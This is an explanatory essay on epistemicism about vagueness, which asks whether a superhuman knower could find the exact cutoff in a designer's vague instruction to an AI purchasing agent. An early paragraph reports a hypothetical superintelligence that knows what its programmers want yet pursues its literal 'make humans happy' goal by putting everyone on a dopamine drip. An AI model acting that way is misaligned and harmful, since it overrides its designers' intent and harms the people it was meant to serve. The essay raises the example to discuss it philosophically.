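# Could a superhuman knower find the hidden sharp boundaries of a designer's vague intentions?

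## What would it mean for a vague intention to have a hidden sharp boundary?

Epistemicism is a theory in the philosophy of language about vague words such as "heap", "tall" and "large". Its defenders hold that every such word has a sharp boundary, fixed by how people use the word, and that the meaning seems blurred only because speakers cannot know where the boundary lies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) lists Chrysippus, a Stoic of the third century BC, among those who held this view. Its best-known modern defender is the Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson. If he is right, a person who forms an intention in vague terms has drawn an exact line without knowing where it is, which raises the question of whether a superhuman knower could find it.

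The question arises from a common assumption in discussions of advanced AI, that a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any person) would know exactly what its designers meant. Optimists argue that a machine clever enough to be dangerous is clever enough to understand its instructions, and so would carry them out as intended. Pessimists answer that the system could know what its designers wanted and still pursue whatever goal they had actually built into it. A commenter in the forum discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* ascribes this answer to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence. The example there is a system with the goal "make humans happy" that puts everyone on a dopamine drip while fully understanding that its programmers did not want this. The two sides disagree about what would motivate the system,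 but both assume it would know what its designers meant. That assumption is reasonable for the dopamine drip, where the intention is clear, but most instructions also have cases where it is unclear.

### A designer and her purchasing agent

Suppose a designer builds an AI purchasing agent to order supplies for her small company, and tells it to ask her before any "large purchase". A $12 box of pens is clearly not a large purchase, and a $300,000 machine clearly is. But she cannot say whether a $4,000 printer counts, even though she knows its exact price, what it is for and the state of the company's accounts. The printer is a borderline case, a case in which competent speakers cannot tell whether a word applies even when they know all the other relevant facts. A word is vague if it has borderline cases.

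Part of the trouble with "large" is that it depends on the setting, since a large purchase for a bicycle shop is a small one for a hospital. But fixing the setting does not remove the borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* points out that some people are borderline tall even for their own group. Likewise, changing "large" to "large for this company, this year" leaves the designer just as unsure whether the printer counts.

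The epistemicist claims that the designer's intention has a sharp boundary even though she never thought of a figure, and that she has no private access to it. If she had a figure in mind, say $4,137, and simply hadn't mentioned it, her intention would also have a hidden boundary, but she could state it on request. The vagueness is not only in her choice of words. The same encyclopedia entry reports the view that words are vague because the concepts they express are vague; someone who loses the power of speech does not start to think precisely as a result. So the designer could not remove the vagueness by consulting the thought behind her sentence.

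The designer can settle the matter by telling the agent to ask about anything from $5,000 up. That is a new instruction, and often a better one, but she discovers nothing about the old one by giving it, just as someone who decides that "child" will mean "person under eighteen" doesn't discover when childhood ends.

### The argument for a cutoff

Possible purchases can be lined up by price, from $1 to $1,000,000, in one-dollar steps. This is a sorites series (from the Greek *soros*, a heap), a row of cases with a clear case of a word at one end and a clear non-case at the other, each differing slightly from the next. It produces an ancient paradox. A $1 purchase is not large. One dollar never seems to make the difference, so if a purchase of *n* dollars is not large, neither is a purchase of *n* + 1 dollars. Applying that principle 999,999 times leads to the absurd conclusion that a million-dollar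 purchase is not large.

Something in the reasoning has to go, and the principle about one dollar is the natural suspect. Denying it has a consequence, though. Write *L*(*n*) for "a purchase of *n* dollars is large". The starting points are that *L*(1) is false and *L*(1,000,000) is true. Some whole numbers in the series therefore satisfy *L*, and any collection of whole numbers from 1 upward that is not empty has a smallest member. Call it *k*. It cannot be 1, so *k* − 1 is also in the series, and since *k* is the smallest large amount, *k* − 1 is not large:

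not-*L*(*k* − 1) and *L*(*k*).

One dollar does make the difference at *k*. This is the cutoff, the exact point at which a vague word starts or stops applying. The proof doesn't show what *k* is. Williamson (2016), who makes the argument with grains of sand, grants that the conclusion sounds as ridiculous as the paradox it replaces.

A single cutoff requires one more assumption, that any purchase more expensive than a large one is also large. Most people would grant this without noticing. Without it there is still a smallest large amount, but the word "large" might stop applying and start again several times at higher amounts. Watson (2026), in *Vagueness*, builds a dissenting version of epistemicism on a possibility of this kind. He keeps the claim that every borderline statement is true or false, but denies that a sharp line separates the true ones from the false ones, because he thinks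 the cases to which a word applies are scattered among the borderline cases. The assumption looks safe for the designer's instruction, since she would be surprised to learn that she wanted to hear about a $4,000 order but not about an otherwise identical one at $4,001.

The argument uses only classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics. Williamson also argues for bivalence, the principle that every statement of the relevant kind, including "the printer is a large purchase", is either true or false. Dorr (2005), in *Williamson on Epistemicism*, sets out the two premises. If someone says that *P*, what she says is true if and only if *P*, and false if and only if not *P*. Suppose that "the printer is a large purchase" is neither true nor false. Since it is not true, the first premise implies that the printer is not a large purchase. Since it is not false, the second implies that it is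 not the case that the printer is not a large purchase. These conclusions contradict each other, so the statement is either true or false.

Wright (1994), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, finds two ways to resist Williamson's argument. One is to read "if and only if" more weakly, so that whenever either side is true the other is too, with no guarantee that they match otherwise. If the statement about the printer has no truth value, then the further statement that it is true is false, so the two sides do not match. We then cannot infer "the printer is not a large purchase" from "it is not true that the printer is a large purchase", and no contradiction follows. The other way, which Wright prefers, is to stop describing borderline cases as neither true nor false. He argues that two competent people may permissibly disagree about the printer, and that the matter is open in a sense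 compatible with either verdict. Someone who accepts this never makes the supposition that Williamson's argument refutes.

So the argument for bivalence is not conclusive. But an opponent who resists it still has to answer Dorr, who shows how to argue for ignorance without mentioning truth. Either the printer is a large purchase or it is not. The designer does not know that it is, and she does not know that it is not. Either way, there is something she does not know. To block this argument, an opponent has to give up the first step or explain how someone can accept it without accepting that there is a fact here of which the designer is ignorant. Williamson's case ultimately rests on what opponents give up by making such moves. His *Précis of "Vagueness"* claims that the epistemic view keeps classical logic and the ordinary principles about truth, which are simple and have succeeded in other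 fields, and that its rivals therefore start at a disadvantage.

Some philosophers think that anyone competent with a word can already rule out a hidden cutoff. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness, Hartry Field denies that a rational man can fear that he has just crossed the threshold of old age. On this view, the designer watching prices rise dollar by dollar likewise cannot seriously worry that $4,137 was the cutoff. The epistemicist can reply by imagining a series of bets. If the designer bets, for each dollar amount, that the cutoff does not fall there, she must lose one of the bets, because the series does pass from small purchases to large ones. Her confidence about each amount taken singly therefore doesn't justify confidence about all of them together. This reply explains how a cutoff could exist even though every particular candidate for it looks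 silly, but it assumes that the ordinary rules of probability hold for vague statements, which Stephen Schiffer, for one, disputes.

### How could use select one amount?

If the logic is right and there is a cutoff, something must put it at one amount rather than another. No law of nature sets a cutoff for the size of purchases, and nobody stipulated one. Williamson answers that meaning supervenes on use, so what a word means can't differ without some difference in how speakers apply it or are disposed to apply it. On this view, those facts about use, together with the speakers' surroundings, fix the cutoff.

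The standard complaint is that people use words far too loosely to fix a sharp boundary. They hesitate over $4,000 printers, disagree with one another, and change their own minds. Nothing in this pattern of use seems to favour $4,137 over $4,138 as the threshold. The same entry reports that many critics accept that a sharp threshold is logically possible, but think it would be a miracle if such loose use produced a finer distinction than any speaker intended.

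Rough usage can in principle yield a sharp boundary, because imprecise inputs can have an exact output. If a thousand shoppers are asked how much a purchase must cost to count as large, their answers will range over several thousand dollars, but those answers will have a median, exact to the cent, that nobody intended and nobody could have guessed. Williamson compares the way a threshold depends on use to long-range weather, where a butterfly on one continent may lead to a tornado on another. The outcome is determinate, but no forecaster can trace how it came about.

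It does not answer the harder half of the complaint, which asks what makes one function of usage, rather than another, the rule that settles meaning. The median, the mean and the lowest price that nine shoppers in ten would call large each give a different cutoff, and the rule could be some far more complicated function. Epistemicists do not claim to know the rule, a gap that also matters for whether a machine could learn the cutoff from data. They reply that the critic assumes speakers must actively settle meaning case by case, when much of it is settled by default. In some cases there is a boundary in the world that stands out from its neighbours, such as the one between gold and other metals. Where nothing stands out, Williamson's default is falsehood, so the printer is not a large purchase unless use does enough to make it one.

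For "large purchase", the default of falsehood has to set the cutoff almost by itself, since prices have no natural boundary between large and not large. But it yields an exact cutoff only if there is an exact point at which use does enough to override the default, and a critic who doubts that "large" has a sharp boundary will doubt that "does enough" has one. Dorr also asks whether a default of falsehood could break every tie. A community might stand in the same relation to two candidates for the mountain it calls "Kilimanjaro", even though the name refers to only one of them.

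So the account of use doesn't independently prove that cutoffs exist. The proof, if there is one, comes from logic. The account describes how cutoffs could exist without magic, and Williamson accepts that this description leaves some things obscure. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *On vagueness*, he likens meanings to children and writes, "The meanings we make can have secrets from us."

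### If there is no cutoff, and if there is

The main rivals of epistemicism deny that there is a hidden boundary. Supervaluationists hold that "large" can be made precise in many equally admissible ways and that usage selects none of them. On their view, it is true that some amount is the smallest large one, but it is not true of any particular amount that it is the smallest. Degree theorists hold that truth comes in degrees, so "this is a large purchase" grows steadily truer as the price rises. On either view, a superintelligence that had learned everything about the designer would find only that the printer is a borderline case, because there is no hidden cutoff to find.

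These theories have problems too, mainly that sharp lines reappear in them. The designer is unsure where large purchases begin, and she is just as unsure where her uncertainty begins. A theorist who puts a middle zone between the large and the not-large has to say where that zone starts, and with infinitely many degrees of truth there are infinitely many such lines to place. The choice between supervaluationism, degree theory and epistemicism is still open. When we ask whether a superhuman knower could find the boundary, we assume epistemicism for the sake of argument and ask what kind of ignorance the epistemicist has in mind.

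Wright says that the epistemicist owes both a reason to believe in the cutoffs and an account of why people cannot locate them. Williamson explains why people cannot locate them by arguing that knowledge requires a margin for error. But the view as its proponents state it does not settle whose ignorance is in question. The *Précis* says that "we" cannot know whether a borderline statement is true or false. Williamson (1996), in *What makes it a heap?*, speaks of boundaries whose location "speakers of the language cannot recognise". A machine trained on far more text than any person could read is not obviously one of "us", and it is not clear that being a speaker of the language is what prevents someone from locating the boundaries.

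The encyclopedia entry on vagueness takes from the philosopher Roy Sorensen a distinction between relative and absolute borderline cases. A relative borderline case is borderline only for a particular means of finding out, so another means might settle it. For example, when detectives learned that identical twins have different fingerprints, they could decide some murder cases in which they had been unable to tell which twin was guilty. No possible method of inquiry could settle an absolute borderline case.

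On one reading of epistemicism, the ignorance comes from human limits. People discriminate coarsely and see only a tiny sample of how others use a word. The designer cannot find the cutoff in her own instruction for roughly the same reason that the detectives could not tell the twins apart. A purchasing agent with enough data and fine enough discrimination might know that the cutoff is $4,137. On the other reading, no knower could find the cutoff, however much it had learned, because of what knowledge is or how meaning depends on use. An agent that reported $4,137 would be guessing, even if it were right.

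## Why do epistemicists say that speakers cannot find the boundary?

To choose between these readings, we need to know why speakers cannot find the cutoff. Epistemicists could refuse to explain this. As Domosławski points out in *The omniscient speaker puzzle* (2024), ignorance is our natural state, so they could ask critics to show first why anyone should expect to know the cutoff. Domosławski doubts that this would satisfy the critics, and Williamson doesn't rely on it. In a passage that Wright quotes, Williamson accepts that he must explain knowledge as well as ignorance. The designer knows that a $12 box of pens is not a large purchase and that a $300,000 machine is one. A good explanation has to show why the designer's way of judging works for the pens and the machine but fails for the printer.

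### Knowing roughly how many leaves

Williamson's explanation begins with a kind of ignorance that has nothing to do with words. In an example that Domosławski uses, someone looks at a tree and can tell that it has more than 100 leaves and fewer than a million. She guesses that it has exactly 10,000, and it does. Her belief is true, but it is not knowledge, because nobody can tell 10,000 leaves from 10,001 by looking. Her knowledge of the tree is inexact, meaning that she knows the number lies within some range without knowing the number itself.

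Her guess was lucky because she could easily have been wrong, and we can show this by changing either the tree or the guess. In what Domosławski calls the Plasticity Approach, the tree has one more leaf but looks the same to her, and she still guesses 10,000 and is wrong. In the Methods Approach, the tree keeps its 10,000 leaves, and she judges in the same way but arrives at 10,001.

Williamson holds that this prevents her from knowing. His safety condition, in Domosławski's wording, is "If one knows, one could not easily have been wrong in a similar case." The condition is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient. Remote possibilities of error do not violate it. The onlooker would be wrong to think that she was looking at a tree if someone had replaced it overnight with a plastic replica, but she knows that it is a tree unless there was a real danger of that.

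It is harder to say how similar a case has to be. Williamson concedes that nobody can specify this without already relying on judgements about what people know, and that anyone who used the condition to decide hard cases would probably get some of them wrong. He thinks the condition can still reveal how knowledge is structured. *Can Vagueness Cut Out At Any Order?* quotes his remark in *Knowledge and its Limits* (2000) that the vagueness in "sufficiently similar" matches the vagueness in "reliable" and "knows". If "knows" is vague, an account of knowledge in perfectly precise terms would probably be wrong.

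### From safety to a margin for error

Safety is a condition on beliefs. From it Williamson derives a condition on the facts that people have beliefs about. Suppose that the onlooker knows that the tree has at least 8,000 leaves. In a similar case in which it has slightly fewer leaves than it actually has, it looks the same to her, so she still believes that it has at least 8,000. Safety requires her belief to be true in that case too, so the tree must have at least 8,000 leaves there as well. This gives the ordinary margin-for-error principle. Write *K*(*P*) for "she knows that *P*":

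if *K*(*P*) in case *a*, then *P* in every case *b* that is sufficiently similar to *a*.

A person knows something only if it would still be true if things were slightly different. The margin for error is the range of similar cases in which it must be true.

Suppose that, given the onlooker's eyesight, a case is sufficiently similar if the number of leaves is within 2,000 of the actual 10,000, so the similar cases run from 8,000 leaves to 12,000. She can know that the tree has at least 8,000 leaves, because that is true in all of them. She cannot know that it has at least 8,001, although it does, because that is false in one of them. She also cannot know that it has exactly 10,000, because that is true in only one of the 4,001 cases. As Sennet notes in *Semantic plasticity and epistemicism* (2012), the margin depends on the observer's eyesight. A person with sharper eyes could know more about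 the number, and someone who picked the leaves and counted them carefully could know it exactly.

The derivation assumes that the number of leaves could easily have been different, and that the onlooker's belief would still have been the same. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, objects to the first assumption on the grounds that in some cases of inexact knowledge the relevant quantity stays fixed across all the close cases. The second assumption matters because if the onlooker could somehow register every leaf, then in a case with 7,999 leaves she would no longer believe that there were at least 8,000, and that case would not count against her knowledge.

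The principle explains why someone might be unable to locate the boundary in a series of cases. Wright sets out the reasoning with a row of coloured patches that runs from red to orange, each barely distinguishable from the next. To know where red ends, a viewer would have to know that a certain patch is red and that its neighbour is orange. But her impression that a patch is red is a reliable sign of its colour only if the patches on either side are red too. So if she knows that the patch is red, its neighbour is also red. Nobody can know a falsehood, so she cannot know that the neighbour is orange. This holds wherever the boundary lies, even if she is looking straight at it.

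### Why the ordinary principle is not enough

The designer's difficulty is different, because she knows the printer's exact price and is still unsure. Williamson's explanation covers her only if there is some other way she could easily have been wrong.

To make the argument easier to follow, suppose from here on that the designer's company is very small, and that the doubtful purchases cost around $500 rather than $4,000. Suppose also that the cutoff is exactly $500, so a $500 purchase is large and a $499 purchase is not. The designer is considering a $500 office chair. After some hesitation, she comes to believe what she would express by saying "A $500 purchase is large". Her belief is true, and the epistemicist has to explain why it is not knowledge.

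The ordinary principle would explain this if there were a similar case in which a $500 purchase was not large. Cases in which the chair costs $480 have no bearing on whether a $500 purchase is large. A $500 purchase might not be large for a richer company, but the designer's question is about a company in exactly the same position as hers, with the same accounts. If $500 is a large purchase for a company in that position, it is arguably so in every possible case. That would make the belief a necessary truth, one that could not have been false.

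In *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, his 2016 answer to the philosopher Juhani Yli-Vakkuri, Williamson gives an example in which the necessity is easier to see. Suppose that 17 is a borderline case of a small number. It is unclear whether 17 is small, but if it is, it could not have failed to be, since a number's size cannot vary. Dorr concludes more generally that no principle of the ordinary form can explain why we fail to know a necessary truth. A necessary truth is true in every case, including every similar one, so a belief in it satisfies the principle however carelessly the belief was formed.

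The problem also arises where vagueness plays no part. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two prime numbers. If it is true, it is necessarily true, but someone who guesses that it is true does not thereby know it. As Domosławski explains, guessing could easily have led that person into error even if this particular guess happens to be right. Williamson describes a person who plumps irrationally for a true mathematical statement. He could not have been wrong about that statement, but he could easily have plumped in a similar way for a different one that was false. So even in mathematics we have to ask whether the believer could easily have believed some other proposition that was false. (By a proposition, philosophers mean what someone believes or says, as opposed to the words used to express it.)

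### The same words with another meaning

The designer could easily have believed a different proposition while using the same sentence. Suppose English speakers had been slightly more reluctant to call purchases large. The cutoff would then have been slightly higher, and "A $500 purchase is large" would have expressed a different, false proposition, but she would still have accepted the sentence.

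Williamson therefore offers a second version of the margin-for-error principle, which applies to a judgement whose content can vary. Adapting Dorr's formulation to sentences, let *s* be the sentence that a person accepts:

if she knows in case *a* what she expresses with *s*, then in every sufficiently similar case *b* in which she accepts *s*, what *s* expresses in *b* is true in *b*.

On this principle, a person who knows something by accepting a sentence could not easily have accepted the same sentence and believed something false. The ordinary principle concerns whether the same proposition is true in similar cases, but here we hold the sentence fixed and let the proposition change. Sennet quotes an example from Williamson's book *Vagueness* in which a man says that everyone with certain exact physical measurements is thin. If this is true, it is necessarily true, so he could not have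 asserted that proposition falsely. But he could easily have used the same words to express a different proposition, which was necessarily false.

John Hawthorne, another philosopher, introduced the term "semantic plasticity" for the underlying phenomenon. A word is semantically plastic if slight differences in its use change its meaning. Hawthorne's definition also requires that speakers be insensitive to how these differences change the meaning. Sennet drops this condition to separate facts about meaning from facts about what speakers can detect. Domosławski keeps it, because otherwise the term would cover changes that have nothing to do with vagueness. For example, the parents of the tennis player Venus Williams could easily have named her "Serena", which would have given that name a different meaning, but this possibility does not make the name vague. Treating insensitivity separately,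 as Sennet does, is clearer here because it is the part of the explanation that depends on the knower.

Plasticity is different from how easily a thing could have changed. Following Hawthorne, Sennet gives the example of someone who narrowly avoids falling off a cliff. "Fell off a cliff" could easily have been true of that person, but the phrase would still have meant the same thing.

### Worldly and semantic differences

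In his reply to Yli-Vakkuri, Williamson draws a general distinction between worldly and semantic differences. Suppose someone accepts the sentence "Jack is bald" in two similar cases, but what they believe is true in one and false in the other. The difference may be worldly, if Jack has less hair in one case than in the other while the sentence expresses the same proposition in both. Or it may be semantic, if Jack's scalp is exactly the same but people use "bald" slightly differently. The sentence then means in one case that Jack is bald and in the other that he is bald*, which is slightly more demanding. Two cases can also differ in both ways.

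Most discussions of safety in epistemology consider only worldly differences between cases. That is enough for the onlooker and her tree, because the risk is that the tree could have had more or fewer leaves. Williamson proposes that in ordinary borderline cases, the possible errors that block knowledge are those in similar cases that differ semantically but not in worldly respects. Yli-Vakkuri adds in *Epistemicism and modality* (2016) that what the speaker believes in the similar case must be false in that case. If it is true there, she has made no mistake and her knowledge is not threatened, even if the same belief would be false about the actual world. The similar case must also match the actual one in the relevant physical facts. If Tim had been fatter, "Tim is thin" might have been false, and this possibility may prevent someone from knowing that he is thin, but not because "thin" is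 vague.

Semantic and worldly differences are not completely separate, because people's use of words is part of the world. In the sentence "'Jack is bald' is true if and only if Jack is bald", a change in how people use "bald" is a semantic difference for the second half, which uses the word to describe Jack, but a worldly difference for the first half, which is about a sentence containing the word. Williamson accepts that his account needs refinement for such sentences. He assumes for simplicity that the two kinds of difference are independent, as someone calculating probabilities might begin by assuming that an object's shape is independent of its colour. The assumption does little harm in the designer's case, since her sentence is about purchases and does not mention the word "large".

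### A shift of one dollar

Suppose people had used "large purchase" slightly differently, so that the cutoff was $501 instead of $500. If the cutoff were the median of what a thousand shoppers say a large purchase must cost, a few shoppers near the middle could have moved it a dollar by giving slightly higher answers. Whatever the real rule is, the epistemicist thinks it also responds to small changes in use. The price of the chair and the state of the company's accounts are the same whether the cutoff is $500 or $501.

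| | Actual case | Similar case |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff for "large purchase" | $500 | $501 |
| Price of the chair | $500 | $500 |
| Sentence the designer accepts | "A $500 purchase is large" | "A $500 purchase is large" |
| Truth of what she believes | True | False |

The designer accepts the same sentence in both cases because she has noticed no difference between them. She has not heard from the shoppers who changed their answers. Even if she had, she would not know how their answers affect the cutoff, because she does not know the use-to-meaning rule. Domosławski says that speakers are insensitive both to the facts about use and to how those facts determine meaning. The designer could therefore easily have accepted her sentence and believed something false, so by the second version of the principle her true belief is not knowledge.

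The same reasoning applies to a belief about the cutoff itself. If the designer correctly believes "The cutoff is $500", she would still believe it if the cutoff were $501. And as with the leaves, she could have settled on $501, judging in the same way, while the cutoff stayed at $500.

On this explanation, she can still know whether some purchases are large. Suppose that small changes in use could easily have put the cutoff anywhere from $450 to $550, but no further away. A $300,000 machine is a large purchase wherever in that range the cutoff falls, and a $12 box of pens is not. A shift within the range could not make her wrong about either, so vagueness does not prevent her from knowing whether they are large. For amounts from $450 to $549, some possible cutoffs make the purchase large and others don't, so she cannot know whether it is large. *Can Vagueness Cut Out At Any Order?* uses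 this idea to explain what epistemicists mean by "definitely". A sentence is definitely true if it is true on every interpretation that could easily have been the correct one without our noticing any difference.

If the cutoff is $500, the large purchases are exactly those that cost $500 or more, but the designer can know a purchase's price and every other detail of it without knowing that it is one she called "large". Williamson explains this by tying knowledge to the words that express it. People can know that Hesperus is Hesperus without knowing that Hesperus is Phosphorus, although both are names for Venus. He applies this to vagueness with "furze" and "gorse", two names for the same shrub. He assumes that they have exactly the same meaning, but that someone can learn either word without learning the other. People could easily have used one of them slightly more liberally, so that it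 covered slightly earlier ancestors of the plant. So although it is definite that all furze is furze, it is not definite that all furze is gorse.

Since concepts are vague too, the explanation also has to cover silent thought. Williamson, quoted by Dorr, says that a concept's vagueness consists in its differences from other possible concepts that people who grasp it could not distinguish from it. Dorr says the second version of the principle seems to treat a belief as a kind of inner assertion, which could have had a different content. Those who find this implausible might prefer an alternative that he takes from the philosopher Mark Sainsbury. On that view, a person knows something only if the mechanism that caused the belief could not easily have caused a false one, which extends the second version's test for spoken sentences to silent thoughts.

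### How the principle blocks the sorites

Margins for error also suggest why the sorites paradox is so persuasive. The paradox depended on the principle that one dollar never makes the difference:

if not-*L*(*n*), then not-*L*(*n* + 1).

With the cutoff at $500, this is false when *n* is 499 and true for every other amount. Williamson's account supports a weaker principle:

if *K*(not-*L*(*n*)), then not-*L*(*n* + 1).

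If the designer knows that a purchase of *n* dollars is not large, then a purchase of *n* + 1 dollars is not large either. Suppose instead that *n* + 1 dollars were large. Then *n* + 1 would be the cutoff, and a small change in the use of "large" could have put it at *n*. The designer would still have accepted "A purchase of *n* dollars is not large", and she would have been wrong, so she did not know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness states the same principle for childhood. If someone knows that a human being *n* days old is a child, that human being must still be a child a day later, since otherwise the belief was right only by luck.

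The weaker principle has no exceptions. Whenever the designer knows that an amount is not large, the next amount up is not large either. She will therefore never find an amount that she knows is not large but that one more dollar would make large. It is easy to conclude from this, wrongly, that one more dollar never makes an amount large.

We might try to rebuild the paradox from the weaker principle. The designer knows that a $1 purchase is not large, so a $2 purchase is not large. To apply the principle again, we need her to know that a $2 purchase is not large, and so far we have shown only that it is true. Of course she does know it, as anyone would, but the paradox needs a way of getting from each amount to the next without relying on what is obvious about small ones. She could try to work it out from the weaker principle together with the fact that she knows that $1 is not large. But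 to gain knowledge by deduction she must know the premises, and one of the premises is that she knows something. So what she can deduce is this:

if *K*(*K*(not-*L*(*n*))), then *K*(not-*L*(*n* + 1)).

She can know about *n* + 1 dollars by this route only if she knows that she knows about *n* dollars, so each step leaves her with one fewer layer of knowledge.

The paradox would return if anyone who knows something also knows that they know it, an assumption philosophers call the KK principle. Suppose that this principle is correct, that the designer knows the weaker principle, and that she can always gain knowledge by deduction from what she knows. She knows that a $1 purchase is not large, so by the KK principle she knows that she knows it. She can then deduce, and so come to know, that a $2 purchase is not large. Repeating this 999,998 more times, she would come to know that a $1,000,000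 purchase is not large. But a $1,000,000 purchase is large, and no one can know something false. At least one of the assumptions must therefore be wrong, and Williamson rejects the KK principle.

The tree example shows how someone could know something without knowing that she knows it. If the tree has 10,000 leaves and the margin is 2,000, the onlooker knows that it has at least 8,000. But for all she knows, it has exactly 8,000. If it did, the similar cases would include trees with as few as 6,000 leaves, and she would not know that it had at least 8,000. Since she cannot rule out being in that situation, she does not know that she knows it has at least 8,000.

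The range of possible cutoffs gives a similar result for purchases. Suppose that wherever the cutoff lies, small changes in use could easily have moved it up or down by as much as $50, and that nothing else limits what the designer knows. If the cutoff is $500, she knows that purchases of up to $449 are not large. She knows that she knows this only up to $399, because the cutoff could easily have been $450, and then her knowledge would have stopped at $399. So she knows that a $420 purchase is not large, but she does not know that she knows it. Each further layer of knowledge lowers the limit by another $50, so even for the $12 box of pens she has only nine layers. A fixed margin of $50 is a simplification, and the margin would presumably be smaller for cheaper purchases. But as long as there is some margin, the layers cannot continue all the way up the series, so the reasoning stops before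 it reaches a false conclusion.

Rejecting the KK principle is controversial. Cohen (2023), in *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle*, argues that Williamson's argument against it is fallacious, because a margin for error limits what someone learns from an inexact observation and need not limit everything the person knows. If Cohen is right, we would need some other explanation of why the designer cannot reason her way up the series. But the explanation of why she cannot know that a $500 purchase is large does not use the failure of the KK principle. It needs only three premises:

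1. Knowledge requires safety. A belief is knowledge only if the believer could not easily have been wrong in a similar case, including a case in which the same words had a slightly different meaning.
2. Meaning shifts with use. People could easily have used "large purchase" slightly differently, and its cutoff would then have been slightly different.
3. The knower is insensitive to the shift. If the cutoff had moved by a dollar in this way, the knower's belief would not have moved with it.

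Critics dispute several parts of the explanation, including the first premise, but only the third premise concerns the knower. A knower whose belief about the cutoff changed from $500 to $501 whenever the cutoff did would not make the designer's mistake. Williamson says that native speakers cannot tell the slightly different meanings apart, which leaves open whether a machine could.

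## Is the margin-for-error explanation sound?

Some critics reject the explanation's first premise, that knowledge requires safety even across slight changes of meaning. Others argue that the three premises explain only part of the designer's ignorance, or that they can't support a workable definition of a borderline case. Whether a superhuman knower could find the boundaries depends partly on which of these objections succeed.

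### When the words could easily have meant something else

Magidor and Kearns (2008), in *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, assume for most of their paper that vague words have sharp cutoffs. They attack only Williamson's account of why nobody knows where the cutoffs are. Their target is what they call meta-linguistic belief safety, the principle that someone who knows something by accepting a sentence could not easily have accepted the same sentence when it expressed a falsehood. They argue from a series of cases that a belief can violate this principle and still be knowledge.

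An invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose the designer puts a package on an accurate scale, which shows 1.0005 kilograms. She concludes, "This package weighs more than a kilogram." Unknown to her, the body that defines the kilogram voted last night on whether to make it a thousandth heavier, and the proposal failed by one vote. The change would have taken effect immediately but not been announced until next month. If it had passed, she would have seen the same reading, accepted the same sentence and been wrong. Her belief therefore violates the principle. Yet she seems to know that the package weighs more than a kilogram, because she weighed it and the vote had no effect on the package or the scale.

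A defender of the principle could insist that she does not know, because she was lucky that her scale was still right. But then the failed vote would have deprived everyone of knowledge about every package slightly over a kilogram. Counting only small changes of meaning that speakers fail to notice wouldn't help, since this change would have been both small and unnoticed.

The best reply appeals to mathematics. Guesses there, such as the one about Goldbach's conjecture, already gave Williamson a reason, independent of vagueness, to look beyond differences in the world. He adds that the differences in meaning relevant to mathematics are typically much larger than in cases of vagueness, and that native speakers could notice them. But such guesses are a weaker reason to accept the exact principle that Magidor and Kearns attack. Someone who guesses that a true mathematical statement is true could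 easily have picked a false one instead, but it would usually have been a different sentence. His problem is that he lacks a good method, which the designer has with her scale.

An explanation in terms of method would survive the objection. Even if the meaning of "large" had been impossible to shift, the designer could easily have settled on $501 by the same sort of judging while the cutoff stayed at $500. Mahtani's objection about quantities that stay fixed across the close cases, which she defends against two replies, gives a further reason to prefer such an explanation. If the cutoff for "large purchase" were very hard to move, no shift in meaning would threaten the designer's belief that it was $500, but the designer would still be guessing.

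If Magidor and Kearns are right, the possibility that "large" could easily have meant something slightly different does not by itself prevent anyone from knowing the cutoff. The designer doesn't know it because no instrument detects the cutoff for "large" the way the scale measures weight. A superhuman knower with such an instrument could know the cutoff, but the objection gives no reason to think such an instrument exists.

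### From a condition on knowledge to ignorance

Magidor and Kearns also argue that the principle they criticize, even if correct, would not be enough to show that people cannot know the cutoffs. Mario Gómez-Torrente made a related complaint in 2002, arguing that one of Williamson's two kinds of margin-for-error principle is compatible with epistemicism being false, given assumptions an epistemicist could accept.

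A margin-for-error principle about sentences allows for knowing the cutoff, because it rules out as knowledge only beliefs that would have stayed the same if the cutoff had moved. Epistemicists have good reason to say that people's beliefs would have stayed the same, but they would need a separate argument to say this about a superhuman knower's beliefs.

Gómez-Torrente also argued that the other kind of principle has unacceptable consequences. In the same year Delia Graff (later Delia Graff Fara) argued that a theory of knowledge based on margins for error has a consequence that counts against epistemicism. The designer's example shows how margins can produce uncomfortable results. With a fixed margin of $50, she had only nine layers of knowledge about the $12 box of pens. The pens are a very clear case, and it is hard to say what she is missing at the tenth layer.

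Williamson replied to both critics in *Epistemicist models* (2002). He thinks their papers add to our understanding of the fine structure of vagueness without undermining the epistemicist interpretation. An epistemicist can take the same attitude to the pens. The designer needs only one layer to know that they are not a large purchase, and she still has that layer when the tenth is missing. The strange result might also show only that a fixed-margin model is too simple.

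If such objections succeeded, they would discredit a way of modelling knowledge, but they would not make the cutoff easier to find. A knower with a smaller margin would have more layers of knowledge. With a margin of $5, it would have ninety-seven layers about the pens and still not know the cutoff.

### Why the whole borderline area?

According to Wright, Williamson's explanation of why we cannot locate the cutoffs "explains too little". The reasoning about the coloured patches shows only that the designer cannot know that a $499 purchase is not large and a $500 purchase is. But Wright observes that people also cannot rule out many places where the cutoff does not lie. For example, the cutoff is not at $520, but the designer cannot rule that amount out. She could if she knew that the cutoff was $500, but perhaps she could also do so without knowing the cutoff. To explain her ignorance about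 $520, Williamson would have to show that she could not rule it out any other way.

He can answer with the meta-linguistic principle. Suppose the designer believes "The cutoff is not $520". If small changes in use could easily have put the cutoff at $520, she could easily have had this belief and been wrong. The same is true for every other amount where the cutoff could easily have been.

This reply works only if the cutoff could easily have moved far enough. If the cutoff is the median of the thousand shoppers' answers, a few changed answers might have moved it by a dollar or two, but hardly by $50. If such shifts were the only obstacle, the designer should be ignorant only about a handful of amounts near $500. But she hesitates over a much wider range, so most of her uncertainty must come from not knowing the answers or the rule. Epistemicists can accept this, but it makes their explanation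 depend more on what speakers happen not to know.

This would mean that a superhuman knower could succeed to some degree. Wright suggests that better information might rule out some locations for the cutoff, even if it could never reveal where the cutoff is. An agent might learn that a $540 purchase is large without learning whether a $505 purchase is.

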